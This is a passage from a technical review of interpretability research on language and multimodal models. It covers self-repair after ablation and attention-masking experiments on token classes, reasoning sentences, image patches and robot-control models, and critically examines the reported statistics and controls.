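In the sentences about John and Mary, for example, three heads in GPT-2 small help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects would predict.

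To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much more removing each head mattered after the first three heads had been removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. As a control, they took 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the original set in depth, damage and change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave a score of only 0.40, so damage alone does not reveal the backups.

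Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text and defined it as

self-repair = change in the answer's output logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

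Some self-repair happens without backup components. Before computing the output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains, including other support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and have less to cancel when the head is removed.

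The newest follow-up is by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that standing opposition of this kind explains self-repair in general. They asked four models from different families whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

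contribution of unit r = own(r) + γ(r) · λ

Here own(r) is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ(r) is how strongly the unit responds to it. For 68 of 81 units, γ was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, so these units oppose the main signal, and oppose it less as it weakens. Deleting the signal then looks like repair, although nothing new has switched on. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a sudden rise. The fitted lines predicted the results at two strengths left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

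Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 will not hold for a model's units in general. Their account can also fit the "dormant" backups of Gong and colleagues. If own(r) and γ(r) cancel at normal strength, a unit contributes nothing to the intact model and looks dormant, even though it responds to every change in the signal. Both studies disagree with Rushing and Nanda about the normalisation step. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to this step.

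 Gong and colleagues, for their part, could pick out the backups even more clearly when they held that step fixed.

All these studies remove the output of heads, neurons or layers. Attention knockouts leave those parts working, but later layers could compensate in the same way, so self-repair, like leakage, is a reason to distrust small effects. It is less of a problem for large effects, because compensation tends to be incomplete and so usually makes them look smaller than they are. Trying several strengths of suppression can help distinguish a gradual response from a threshold.

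### Checking suppression against resampling: Thought Anchors

Researchers can also validate suppression by comparing it with a method that leaves the model's internals unchanged. *Thought Anchors* did this for written reasoning, using a 48-layer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It used ten difficult maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each to avoid the bias of testing only correct answers. The 20 reasoning traces averaged 144 sentences.

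The study measured the importance of sentences in three ways. The first was resampling. At each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write something else. They kept only the replacements with a clearly different meaning and compared the final answers. To measure how sentence i influences a later sentence j, they used

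influence of i on j = P(a sentence like j appears, with i kept) − P(a sentence like j appears, with i replaced)

In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt generally influenced the final answer more than calculations did.

The second method used attention weights. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and *Thought Anchors* calls them receiver heads. The 16 most concentrated ones also attended more to sentences in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks earlier work. To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers removed 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they removed receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they removed other heads from the same layers. Most of the drop therefore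 came from removing so many heads, and only about ten percentage points came from which heads they removed.

In the third method, suppression, the researchers hid one sentence from all later tokens, in every head and layer, without changing the text. At each later token they calculated the KL divergence from the normal prediction, then averaged its logarithm over each sentence. The mask also changes the internal states of the sentences in between, though not their wording, so *Thought Anchors* is only partly right to describe the result as the direct effect of one sentence on another.

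In one case study, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, then converted the number to decimal and got the correct answer, 19. The answers conflicted, and the model worked out that leading zeros do not count. Suppression linked the first sentence expressing doubt about 20 to the later one stating 19, and that one to the sentence about why the answers differed. These links make sense, but the researchers interpreted them after reading the solution, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison across all the traces.

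For that comparison, the researchers measured each sentence's influence on each later sentence by suppression and by resampling, then correlated the two measures. The rank correlation averaged 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27) and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, it averaged 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). Receiver-head scores correlated about as weakly with resampling (0.22) and suppression (0.19).

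The agreement between suppression and resampling is modest in practical terms, though *Thought Anchors* calls it substantial given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means that the two methods agree on which of two randomly chosen pairs of sentences has the stronger link about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.34 raises this to about 62%.

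Some disagreement is expected because resampling lets everything after the replaced sentence change, while suppression keeps the text fixed. The resampling scores also contain random error, since each condition has only 100 continuations, and fewer after filtering. Splitting the continuations in half and correlating the two sets of scores would show how consistent the resampling scores are, and therefore how strongly they could correlate with the suppression scores.

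Even the modest correlation may partly reflect the distance between sentences. Both methods probably show neighbouring sentences influencing each other more than distant ones, which would produce a positive correlation even if their results had nothing else in common. Restricting the comparison to sentences fewer than five apart reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A better test would compare only pairs that are the same number of sentences apart.

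The consistency across traces makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the 20 traces come from only ten problems and one model. Suppression probably detects some of the real dependence between sentences, but the agreement is too weak to trust any single link without checking it by resampling. The researchers list the unfamiliar state of the altered model as a limitation, and hiding a whole sentence at every layer is a much larger intervention than hiding a few words in a short window.

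## A worked case: punctuation, content words and function words in LLaMA 2

*LayerCake* hides a single class of words in a limited range of layers, rather than whole sentences in every layer. It first measures how much accuracy LLaMA 2 loses from hiding each class at each depth, then uses the damaged model's predictions to improve the normal model's answers.

### Sorting the tokens and dividing the layers

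The researchers tagged the words with NLTK, a language-processing library, and sorted them by these rules:

| Class | Members |
|---|---|
| Punctuation | The opening marker, line breaks, commas, full stops, question marks, colons, quotation marks |
| Function words | Pronouns, forms of "be", question words, prepositions, determiners, conjunctions, modal verbs, "to", and prefixes such as "Q" |
| Content words | Nouns, other verbs, adjectives, numbers and some adverbs |

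In the question about Japan, the line break after the question mark also counts as punctuation, so there are three punctuation tokens and four tokens in each of the other classes.

The researchers then measured attention in the 7B version of LLaMA 2, which has 32 layers, using questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each question, they took the attention weights from the first token of the answer, added them up within each class, and averaged the totals over all questions. They used the results to divide the model into four stages.

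| Layers | Their name for the stage | Attention from the first answer token |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Structural encoding | Punctuation receives the most |
| 5–16 | Semantic grounding | Attention shifts towards content words |
| 17–27 | Semantic consolidation | The share of content words declines |
| 28–31 | Final prediction | The share of content words rises again |

Function words received little attention at any depth. The names of the stages are interpretations, since the measurements show only where attention goes.

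### Hiding each class at each stage

To suppress a class T in layer l, the researchers changed the attention logits from the output position n to each earlier token j:

new s(n, j) = −∞ if token j belongs to T, and s(n, j) otherwise

The softmax then renormalises the remaining weights, so this is masking. The code applies the mask at every generated token. The mask hides the class only from the position that predicts the next token, so the other words in the question can still attend to that class.

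They tested all 12 combinations of class and stage on HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 passages for which a model must pick the most plausible continuation. LLaMA 2 normally gets 75.68% right. Suppression in the first stage lowered accuracy the most. Punctuation mattered more than content words, and function words had minimal effect. The results appear only in a bar chart without printed values, so the exact drops are unavailable. The chart labels the last stage 18–31, presumably a misprint for 28–31.

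The first stage has only five layers and the second has twelve, so the width of the window does not explain the first stage's strong effect. A weak effect in the last stage would be harder to interpret, because that stage has only four layers.

In the Japan example, the answer changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo" when the researchers applied two masks together, one to punctuation in the early layers and one to content words in the middle layers. The example cannot show which mask caused the change, or whether either would have been enough alone.

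The wrong answer, sumo, is a Japanese sport, so the model very probably still had the information that the question was about a sport in Japan. The output position could have attended to "Japan" in layers 0 to 4 or after layer 16, or received its content through the question mark. The model may have lost some detail, such as the importance of "most popular", or only the small advantage that "Baseball" had over a common misconception. The answer's probabilities before and after each mask would help to decide between these.

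### Subtracting the damaged model's predictions

The second use of suppression is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses the next token by comparing two sets of predictions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the original method considers only tokens that are plausible under a strong model, and favours those to which the strong model gives a much higher probability than a weak one does. A later method, DoLa, compares the final layer of a single model with an earlier layer.

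*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such methods by what they remove to produce the second set of predictions. Some remove a passage of text, for example, and others remove the heads that retrieve information from earlier tokens. *LayerCake* suppresses attention to one token class at one stage.

Let P(t) be the normal probability of token t and Q(t) its probability under suppression. The new probability is proportional to

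exp[(1 + α) ln P(t) − ln Q(t)] = P(t)^(1 + α) / Q(t)

A larger α gives the normal predictions more influence. If suppression changed nothing, Q would equal P and the formula would give P(t)^α, which ranks the tokens in the same order as P for any positive α. The method therefore depends on how suppression changes the predictions, and it helps when suppression makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one.

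The table shows this for α = 1 and two invented knockouts of a model that slightly prefers "Sumo". For simplicity, it treats all other tokens as a single token.

| Predictions | "Baseball" | "Sumo" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Under knockout 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Contrast with knockout 1 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Under knockout 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
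| Contrast with knockout 2 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.005 |

Knockout 1 pushes the model towards the misconception, "Sumo", so subtracting its predictions corrects the answer to "Baseball". Knockout 2 is less useful, although it lowers the probability of "Baseball" even further. It lowers the probability of "Sumo" more, so subtracting its predictions makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

*LayerCake* hides content words in the middle layers to remove the meaning the model would normally gather there. Hiding punctuation in the early layers is instead expected to make the model attend too much to content words, and so produce mistakes that are relevant to the question. By the paper's account, hiding punctuation therefore works by redistributing attention rather than by removing information that the punctuation holds.

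Each mask also has a threshold in the final method. In layers 0 to 4, the method hides a punctuation token only if its attention weight exceeds 0.1. In layers 5 to 16, it hides the content words only if their total weight exceeds 0.05. It computes one contrast for each mask and averages the two log scores.

### What the TruthfulQA scores measure

To test the pairing of classes and stages, the researchers computed the contrast separately for punctuation and content words in each range of layers. The table gives MC1 scores, the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which the model scores the best true answer higher than every false one. Ordinary decoding gets 34.18.

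| Layers | Contrast with punctuation suppressed | Contrast with content words suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 36.20 | 31.01 |
| 5–16 | 32.25 | 37.72 |
| 17–27 | 24.18 | 29.49 |
| 28–31 | 25.82 | 29.24 |
| All | 29.75 | 33.67 |

Only early punctuation and middle content words improve on ordinary decoding. With the pairings swapped, the scores fall below it.

The scores in this table measure how useful the contrast is, not how much damage suppression does, so the 24.18 for punctuation in layers 17 to 27 does not mean that hiding punctuation there hurt the model most. The suppressed model may still have given the right answers high probabilities, in which case subtracting its predictions would penalise them. In the HellaSwag test, which did measure damage, the effects were largest in the first stage, yet the contrast with early content words suppressed scored only 31.01.

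The pairing also depends on the measure. MC2 is the share of probability given to true answers, out of the total for true and false ones. On MC2, suppressing punctuation scored higher than suppressing content words in layers 5 to 16 as well, with 64.15 against 62.87. Ordinary decoding scored 60.44. Suppressing content words in all layers scored 64.38, more than suppressing them in the middle layers alone.

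The gains in MC1 amount to a modest number of questions. The appendix to *LayerCake* lists 817 questions in the dataset, but the scores fit 790 better, since 34.18% is 270 out of 790 and no whole number out of 817 gives that figure. Assuming 790, the model answered 16 more questions correctly with the early punctuation contrast than with ordinary decoding, and 28 more with the middle content word contrast. *LayerCake* gives no confidence intervals. If 100 answers had switched between right and wrong, a net change of at least 16 would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and one of 28 or more less than 1% of the time.

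The content-word score also reflects suppression outside the question, because the method hides the answer's own content words as the model processes the answer. Hiding only the question's content words left MC1 almost the same (37.60) but lowered MC2 from 62.87 to 56.97.

Combining the two contrasts gave an MC1 score of 37.72, the same as for middle-layer content words alone, and an MC2 score of 66.72, just below the 66.93 for early-layer punctuation alone. On the wider set of tests, the full method raised HellaSwag accuracy from 75.68% to 80.28% and the MC1 score of LLaMA 3 8B from 34.68 to 40.13. These are good results for a decoding method, but they provide little evidence about which tokens the model normally uses.

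Contrastive decoding can also improve scores for reasons unrelated to its rationale. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the gains on POPE, which asks vision-language models whether an object is in a picture, are misleading. It proposes checking directly whether the contrast lowers the score for "Yes" when the object is absent but not when it is present. The equivalent test for *LayerCake* would be whether each mask raises the probability of false answers more than that of true ones.

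### How far the HellaSwag result supports the four stages

The HellaSwag experiment is the better evidence about how LLaMA 2 works because it measures the damage directly. It supports the claim that the output position is sensitive to its early-layer attention to the punctuation class, but it does not show that this attention brings in information about the structure of the text, as "structural encoding" implies.

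The main difficulty is that the punctuation class includes the opening marker, which is likely an attention sink. In the Japan example, the marker received strong attention in nearly all layers, so masking it may do damage simply by redistributing attention. The researchers similarly suggest that the large drops may come from disrupting the marker's role as an anchor. They did not mask the marker and the other punctuation separately.

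The threshold in the contrastive method makes the problem worse, because hiding only tokens with weights above 0.1 selects those most likely to be sinks. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.6, at most one token could exceed it in any set of attention weights, because the weights sum to one. MC1 was still 37.72. This could mean that hiding the marker was enough, or that the content-word half of the method was mostly responsible for the result.

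Full stops and commas may still hold content that the model uses. Chauhan and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model but hardly any in Gemma, so the question is open for LLaMA 2.

The boundaries between the stages have a different weakness, because *LayerCake* drew them from the same attention maps that suggested which class matters where, then tested only those four ranges. The experiment can therefore show that layers 0 to 4 matter more than layers 5 to 16, but not that anything changes at layer 5. The stages were at least not fitted to the questions in the accuracy test, since the maps came from TruthfulQA and that test used HellaSwag. The contrast scores lack this protection because they also come from TruthfulQA.

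The number of tokens in each class is also unreported. Punctuation is usually less common than content words in ordinary prose, so the number of hidden tokens is unlikely to explain a larger effect from punctuation. But the amount of attention moved could easily explain it, since punctuation receives the most attention in the early layers. Function words received little attention, so their small effect was to be expected.

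Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control that would settle these questions. The appendix varies the two thresholds and gives example answers, but there is no test with random or attention-matched tokens, and no amplification run.

A result in *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (Li, 2026) shows why random controls are needed. Li hid 10% of the tokens at random in every layer of a small softmax model, sparing the first four positions to avoid sinks. The resulting change in the attention layers' output was, on average, 57% as large as the normal output. Hiding ordinary tokens can therefore disturb a model substantially, even when its main sink stays in place.

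### Do function words matter? Evidence from learned gates

Some recent models learn which tokens they can do without. For each token, the model computes a gate, a number between zero and one that scales down part of the model's calculation. A penalty during training pushes the gates towards zero, so they should stay high only where they help prediction. The gates give independent evidence about token classes because the model is trained without labels for function words.

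Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, added gates to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2-1B and trained the whole model further. In one short arithmetic problem, function words had lower gate values than content words, especially in later layers. The opening marker and punctuation had very high values. Across three datasets, the opening marker had the highest average gate value of any token. In a separate comparison by word type, prepositions had consistently low gate values in the attention layers.

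This agrees with the order in *LayerCake*, but the two studies measure different things. A gate in this model controls how much a layer adds to the residual stream at the token's own position, while suppression controls how much other positions take from that token. For example, the opening marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so a high gate there cannot mean that the layer is adding information from the text. The gate may be high because the layer has to process the marker in a particular way for it to act as a sink.

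The differences between gates were also tiny. In one attention layer, the gates clustered around 0.685, 0.692 and 0.702, so a token in the lowest cluster kept almost 98% as much of the layer's output as one in the highest. Laitenberger and colleagues rank tokens by these small differences, which works for deciding what to skip but is weak evidence of how much each class matters. Further training of the model probably shaped the result too. With 15% less computation, accuracy on tasks that require written answers fell from 23.2% to 12.7% when they froze the model and trained only the gates.

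Li's gates are closer to suppression because they change what later positions can read. For a token with gate g, the next layer adds ln g to its attention logits and multiplies its value vector by g. In the softmax model with the usual position encoding, the mean gate was 0.144 for function words, 0.213 for content words and 0.224 for punctuation. Function words had the lowest mean gate in all four versions of the model.

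These models had only 123 million parameters, and Li trained each version once. They also learned with the gates in place, so they may have learned to keep less information at function words than an ordinary model would. The gates were also not an ideal guide to which tokens a softmax model can do without. A simpler rule, which kept the most attended and the most recent tokens, gave a lower perplexity with the same number of stored tokens (22.15 against 22.51).

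Studies of which stored tokens a model should keep help to distinguish the opening marker from other punctuation. In *Fast KVzip* (2026), about half the heads of a Qwen2.5 model, mostly in early layers, kept only a small share of the tokens. The heads that kept under 5% mainly retained punctuation and line breaks, which is consistent with punctuation having a role in early layers beyond that of the marker. By contrast, *Cache What Lasts* (2025) found that in Qwen3-4B, on a competition maths problem, the initial token scored high while punctuation and spaces scored low. Those scores are averages over all layers, so they could hide a special role for punctuation in the early ones. The same study found heads that tend to keep pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions.

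A suppression experiment on the same LLaMA 2 model provides the strongest evidence against dismissing function words. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave the model four solved examples followed by a new text to classify. They controlled which parts of the examples the new text could attend to, always leaving the answer labels visible. They classed both function words and punctuation as stopwords, and the repeated words "Article:" and "Answer:" as template tokens.

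| Parts of the examples visible besides the labels | Average accuracy on six datasets |
|---|---|
| No examples at all | 36.0% |
| Content words | 37.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 59.4% |
| Everything except content words | 66.9% |
| Everything except stopwords and punctuation | 68.2% |
| Everything | 70.7% |

Stopwords and punctuation were far more useful on their own than content words, even though they were far fewer. Hiding content words lowered the score by only 3.8 percentage points. The low score for content words alone should be treated with some caution, because on four of the six datasets it is identical to the score from a run that should also have left stopwords visible. The 59.4% does not depend on that comparison.

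Bai and colleagues attribute the result to leakage, meaning that other tokens carry information from the content words. The older Llama 7B's accuracy was 54.9% when they deleted the content words from the examples and 72.8% when they only hid them, so the model evidently needs this information but can get it from other tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) also found that deleting function words and punctuation from a text consistently made models perform worse.

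These findings are compatible with *LayerCake*. Direct attention to function words may add little at the output position even if other tokens depend on those words, or if the words store information about a longer prompt. The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that direct attention to function words contributes little to choosing a continuation on HellaSwag, but not the broader claim that function words matter little to the model.

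### An experiment to separate the explanations

A follow-up should reuse LLaMA 2 7B and HellaSwag so that the results are comparable, but divide tokens into four classes: the opening marker, other punctuation, content words and function words. The marker should stay visible whenever the experiment hides one of the other three classes. Researchers should also check for other sinks and treat any they find separately.

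A sliding window of five layers would replace the four stages, giving 28 positions and 112 runs for the four classes. Half of the questions would be used to find the most sensitive window for each class, and the other half to measure its effect. If there is a real boundary near layer 5, the results should change around that depth without anyone choosing it in advance.

For the early effect of punctuation, four interventions would distinguish the main explanations.

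| Explanation | Mask the marker | Zero the marker's weight | Mask other punctuation | Replace other punctuation's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifts to other tokens | Large drop | Small drop | Small drop | Small drop |
| The model relies on the marker's constant contribution | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop | Small drop |
| Other punctuation stores content | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop | Large drop |

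The replacement values would come from the same punctuation marks in unrelated texts. More than one explanation may be right, in which case several columns would show sizeable drops.

Each class except the marker also needs two sets of controls, say 20 random selections with the same number of tokens and 20 with the same average attention weight. No other token is likely to match the marker's weight, so comparing masking with zeroing has to replace the matched control for the marker.

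An amplification run would test the claim that amplification is less stable than suppression. To add as much attention weight as masking removes, the multiplier on the odds of a class with weight w has to be

2(1 − w) / (1 − 2w)

The multiplier needed is 6 for a weight of 0.40, and no multiplier is large enough for a weight of 0.50 or more. The comparison would therefore work for content and function words but often not for the marker.

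For every run, researchers should save the probabilities of all the possible continuations, with and without suppression. They could then calculate both the damage and the usefulness of the contrast from the same data and see whether the two are related. They could also repeat the main runs on GPT-OSS, which has a built-in sink. If the early effect of punctuation came mostly from the opening marker's role as a sink, that effect should be much weaker in GPT-OSS, provided that the first token does receive less attention there.

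Finally, the experiment should hide function words in two ways, first from the output position only and then from every later token. If only the second lowers accuracy by more than the matched controls do, function words affect the output mainly through the other words in the passage.

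## Hiding image, sound and instruction tokens in multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images, video or sound as well as text. In the most common design, all inputs become tokens in a single sequence, so a researcher can hide an image the same way as a word. This doesn't require a tagger, because the software that builds the sequence determines which positions hold each kind of input.

LLaVA-1.5 is a widely studied vision-language model. Wu and colleagues, who hid the patches labelled "sky" from the rest of a picture, describe how models built like it convert a picture into tokens. The model divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. A vision encoder, a separate transformer trained on images, turns each patch into a vector. An adapter, here a two-layer network, then converts these vectors into the form the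 language model uses for words. The 576 image tokens come between the system prompt and the question.

Sound goes through its own encoder. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sequence alternates between the video tokens and the sound tokens of each short stretch of time. Suharitdamrong and colleagues gave the model two video frames per second, with up to 144 tokens per frame.

These classes have clear boundaries in the sequence, but their content overlaps. An encoder mixes information between image patches, or between moments of sound, before the language model receives them. The token for a patch of wall may therefore contain information about the clock beside it, so hiding the clock's patches may not hide the clock completely.

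Some models keep images out of the text sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes designs such as Flamingo, where text positions attend to image tokens through separate cross-attention layers. Masking some image tokens in these layers shifts attention weight only to the remaining image tokens. Hiding all of them requires setting the layer's output to zero.

### Video attention that the answer does not need

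Qwen2.5-Omni 3B attends strongly to video in its last five layers, but hiding the video there does not lower its accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced the attention to a few video tokens, usually the first token of a frame. These tokens are attention sinks, because from layer 31 their vectors are unusually large and peak in the same dimensions as the vector of a sink in the system prompt. The sink in the system prompt had already appeared by layer 15.

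To find where the model does use the video, Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention within a seven-layer window that they moved through the network, using only questions that the model answered correctly. In the early to middle layers, blocking attention between video frames hurt performance on almost every type of question, even those about sound. For example, to decide whether "the man with glasses" speaks most quietly, the model first has to find him in the video. The answer depended on the question's tokens attending to video and sound in the middle layers, and on the last position attending to the question in the late layers. Blocking the last position from attending directly to video or sound had little effect at any depth.

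They then deleted the tokens once their information had apparently passed to other tokens. They removed the video and sound tokens after layer 26, and the question's tokens, except for the answer options, after layer 29. Accuracy on speech recognition fell from 50.25% to 49.75%, a difference of one question out of 201, and accuracy on visual recognition hardly changed. Deletion is a stronger test than hiding tokens from the last position alone, because no position can read the deleted tokens in later layers.

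The question seems to collect information because of its place in the sequence. In another test, the model had to match a sound clip to one of four images, or an image to one of four clips. The input gave the four candidates first, then the question, the item to match and the answer options. Information from the candidates and the question collected at the item to match, then moved to the last position. Information from the candidates also reached the last position through the letters labelling the answer options. These options were competing, since hiding the letters of the wrong ones from the last position raised the probability of the right one.

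Attention to video in late layers matters more when the model writes a description. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues asked the same 3B model to describe what it saw and heard in 500 clips, half of them with a soundtrack from another video. Another language model scored how well the descriptions matched the sound, and the score was 60% for the original clips and 23% for the mismatched ones. Hiding the video from the generated words improved the descriptions of mismatched sound, especially when it was hidden in deeper layers.

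Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent mixing of sound and video in deep layers may be attention to sinks, though they acknowledge that captioning may use a different route. Redistribution of the freed attention does not obviously explain the improvement, because sound tokens received almost no attention after the first few layers and would gain little from it. The two studies may also concern different layers, since attention to video in the captioning study was already high in layers 15 to 30, before the video sinks appeared.

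### The image patches that LLaVA needs

In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) ranked the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B by attention. Each image token's score was the largest attention weight any text token gave it in each layer, averaged over all layers. They hid a chosen share of the image tokens from the text tokens by changing the causal mask. The other image tokens could still attend to the hidden ones and might pass on some of their content.

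Hiding the 90% of image tokens that received the least attention left performance stable, even though only about 58 of the 576 tokens remained visible. Hiding the 10% that received the most attention cut performance on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, by more than half. Performance fell less on questions about larger objects, probably because many patches show the same object.

Average attention is still a crude way to find the important patches. Liu and colleagues also measured how evenly a token's attention is spread over the layers. If p(l) is layer l's share of the attention that the token receives across all layers, then

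entropy = −sum over all layers l of p(l) · ln p(l)

A token that gets all its attention in one layer has an entropy of zero, while one that gets equal attention in each of 32 layers has an entropy of 3.47. In the study, patches showing relevant objects tended to get their attention in particular layers, so their entropy was low.

They compared the two rankings on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using pictures in which the relevant object was marked. The 20% of tokens with the highest average attention included 28.8% of the patches that showed small objects and 21.2% of those that showed large ones. A random 20% would include 20% of either kind on average, so average attention was barely better than chance for large objects. The 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy included 49.7% of the small-object patches and 31.0% of the large-object patches.

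The next table shows the results of hiding the same share of LLaVA's image tokens in three ways. V* tests how well a model finds visual details, RealWorldQA contains questions about everyday scenes, and CountBench tests counting.

| Image tokens hidden from the text | V* | RealWorldQA | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| High entropy | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |
| Random | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
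| Low entropy | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The random control shows that the improvement depends on which tokens the mask hides. However, hiding the supposedly important low-entropy tokens reduced performance only slightly more than hiding random ones. On these tests, entropy seems more useful for finding patches that hurt performance than for finding patches the model needs.

### When attention weights are a good guide

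Tokens that received a lot of attention did not matter in Qwen2.5-Omni but mattered a great deal in LLaVA-1.5. The two studies differ mainly in which layers they covered. Suharitdamrong and colleagues looked at attention in the last five layers, while Liu and colleagues averaged it over all layers and hid the tokens throughout the model.

*VisiPruner* supports this explanation with tests at several depths of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The scores are for GQA, a set of questions about objects in images and how those objects relate to each other.

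| Image tokens hidden or removed | Layers | GQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.95 |
| The 10% with the most attention | 1–2 | 62.0 |
| The 10% with the most attention | 9–15 | 54.09 |
| The 10% with the least attention | 9–15 | 61.93 |
| All | 26 onward | 61.91 |

Attention weights identified important tokens in layers 9 to 15, where the text takes in information from the image. In the first layers, the same patches received the most attention regardless of the question. Averaging over all layers can still find important patches because it includes the middle layers, but attention sinks in other layers make it less accurate. This may be why entropy works better, since a token that acts as a sink through much of the network has high entropy.

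Hiding every image token from the text in layers 1 and 2 lowered the GQA score to 57.41. When *VisiPruner* instead moved all of the attention that text tokens gave to the image onto a single, randomly chosen image token, the score returned to 61.98, although the text tokens could then attend to only one patch. The lower score was evidently due to the text tokens having nowhere to put that attention, rather than to the loss of the image's content.

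In the middle layers, the same change lowered the score to 49.42, compared with 51.73 when the image tokens were masked, so the damage there must come mostly from lost content. This control would be useful for other token classes too, because it keeps the total attention to the class the same while removing most of the information.

### Hiding one kind of object from the rest of a picture

Wu and colleagues used suppression to study how image patches influence each other, rather than how they influence the text. For each layer, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts what a patch shows from its vector. The main dataset, ADE20K, has 150 classes, such as wall, ceiling and sky. The probes did worse just after the adapter than before it, then improved through the layers of the language model.

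To test whether attention between patches causes this improvement, they chose pictures where the model confused two classes, for example by labelling parts of a ceiling as sky. They hid all the patches labelled "sky" from every image patch in every layer, then applied the same probes. The mistaken patches changed to "ceiling" in earlier layers, and fewer errors remained at the end. Hiding the patches correctly labelled "ceiling" had the opposite effect and left more errors than in the unaltered model.

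They conclude that correctly classified patches act as anchors that pull their neighbours towards the right label. A simpler reading is that patches pull each other towards whatever label they have, since nothing in the model marks a label as correct. The mask also stops the hidden patches from attending to each other, so patches labelled "sky" lose support for that label.

General damage to the model would not easily explain why the two masks had opposite effects. The probes could be a source of error, because they were trained on the unaltered model and may misread unusual states, but this would not explain why hiding the wrong class helps. The evidence is a set of selected pictures rather than a score over the whole dataset, so the typical size of the effect is unknown. Hiding an unrelated class of similar size, such as the walls, would be a useful control. Because the mask covered every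 layer, the experiment cannot show which layers the correction happens in.

An object's position in the picture also matters. The model processes patches row by row from the top left, and each patch can attend only to earlier ones. Hiding a floor at the bottom of a picture therefore affects few other patches, while hiding a ceiling can affect almost all of them. Wu and colleagues measured how much this order matters by training a second model whose image patches could attend to both earlier and later ones. Accuracy at the first patch rose by 14.35 percentage points, and the gain shrank over later patches.

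### Robot control: two models that read in opposite directions

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid tokens in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In π0.5, image and text tokens can attend to each other. OpenVLA uses causal attention, and the image comes before a prompt of the form "What action should the robot take to…?"

The masks hid image tokens, instruction tokens and structural tokens such as the opening marker and line break. Some applied while the model processed its input, and others while it produced actions. The table gives success rates in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts in each of four task groups. LIBERO-10 contains long tasks, usually with two steps. The masks in the table covered all layers.

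| Model and hidden tokens | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5**, none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Images, from actions | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Instruction, from actions | 86.0% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Opening marker and line break, from actions | 57.5% | 97.5% | 88.4% |
| All text, from actions | 39.0% | 96.5% | 83.1% |
| Images and text, from each other | 0.0% | 11.5% | 40.0% |
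| Images and text, from each other, and all text from actions | 71.5% | 10.5% | 49.6% |
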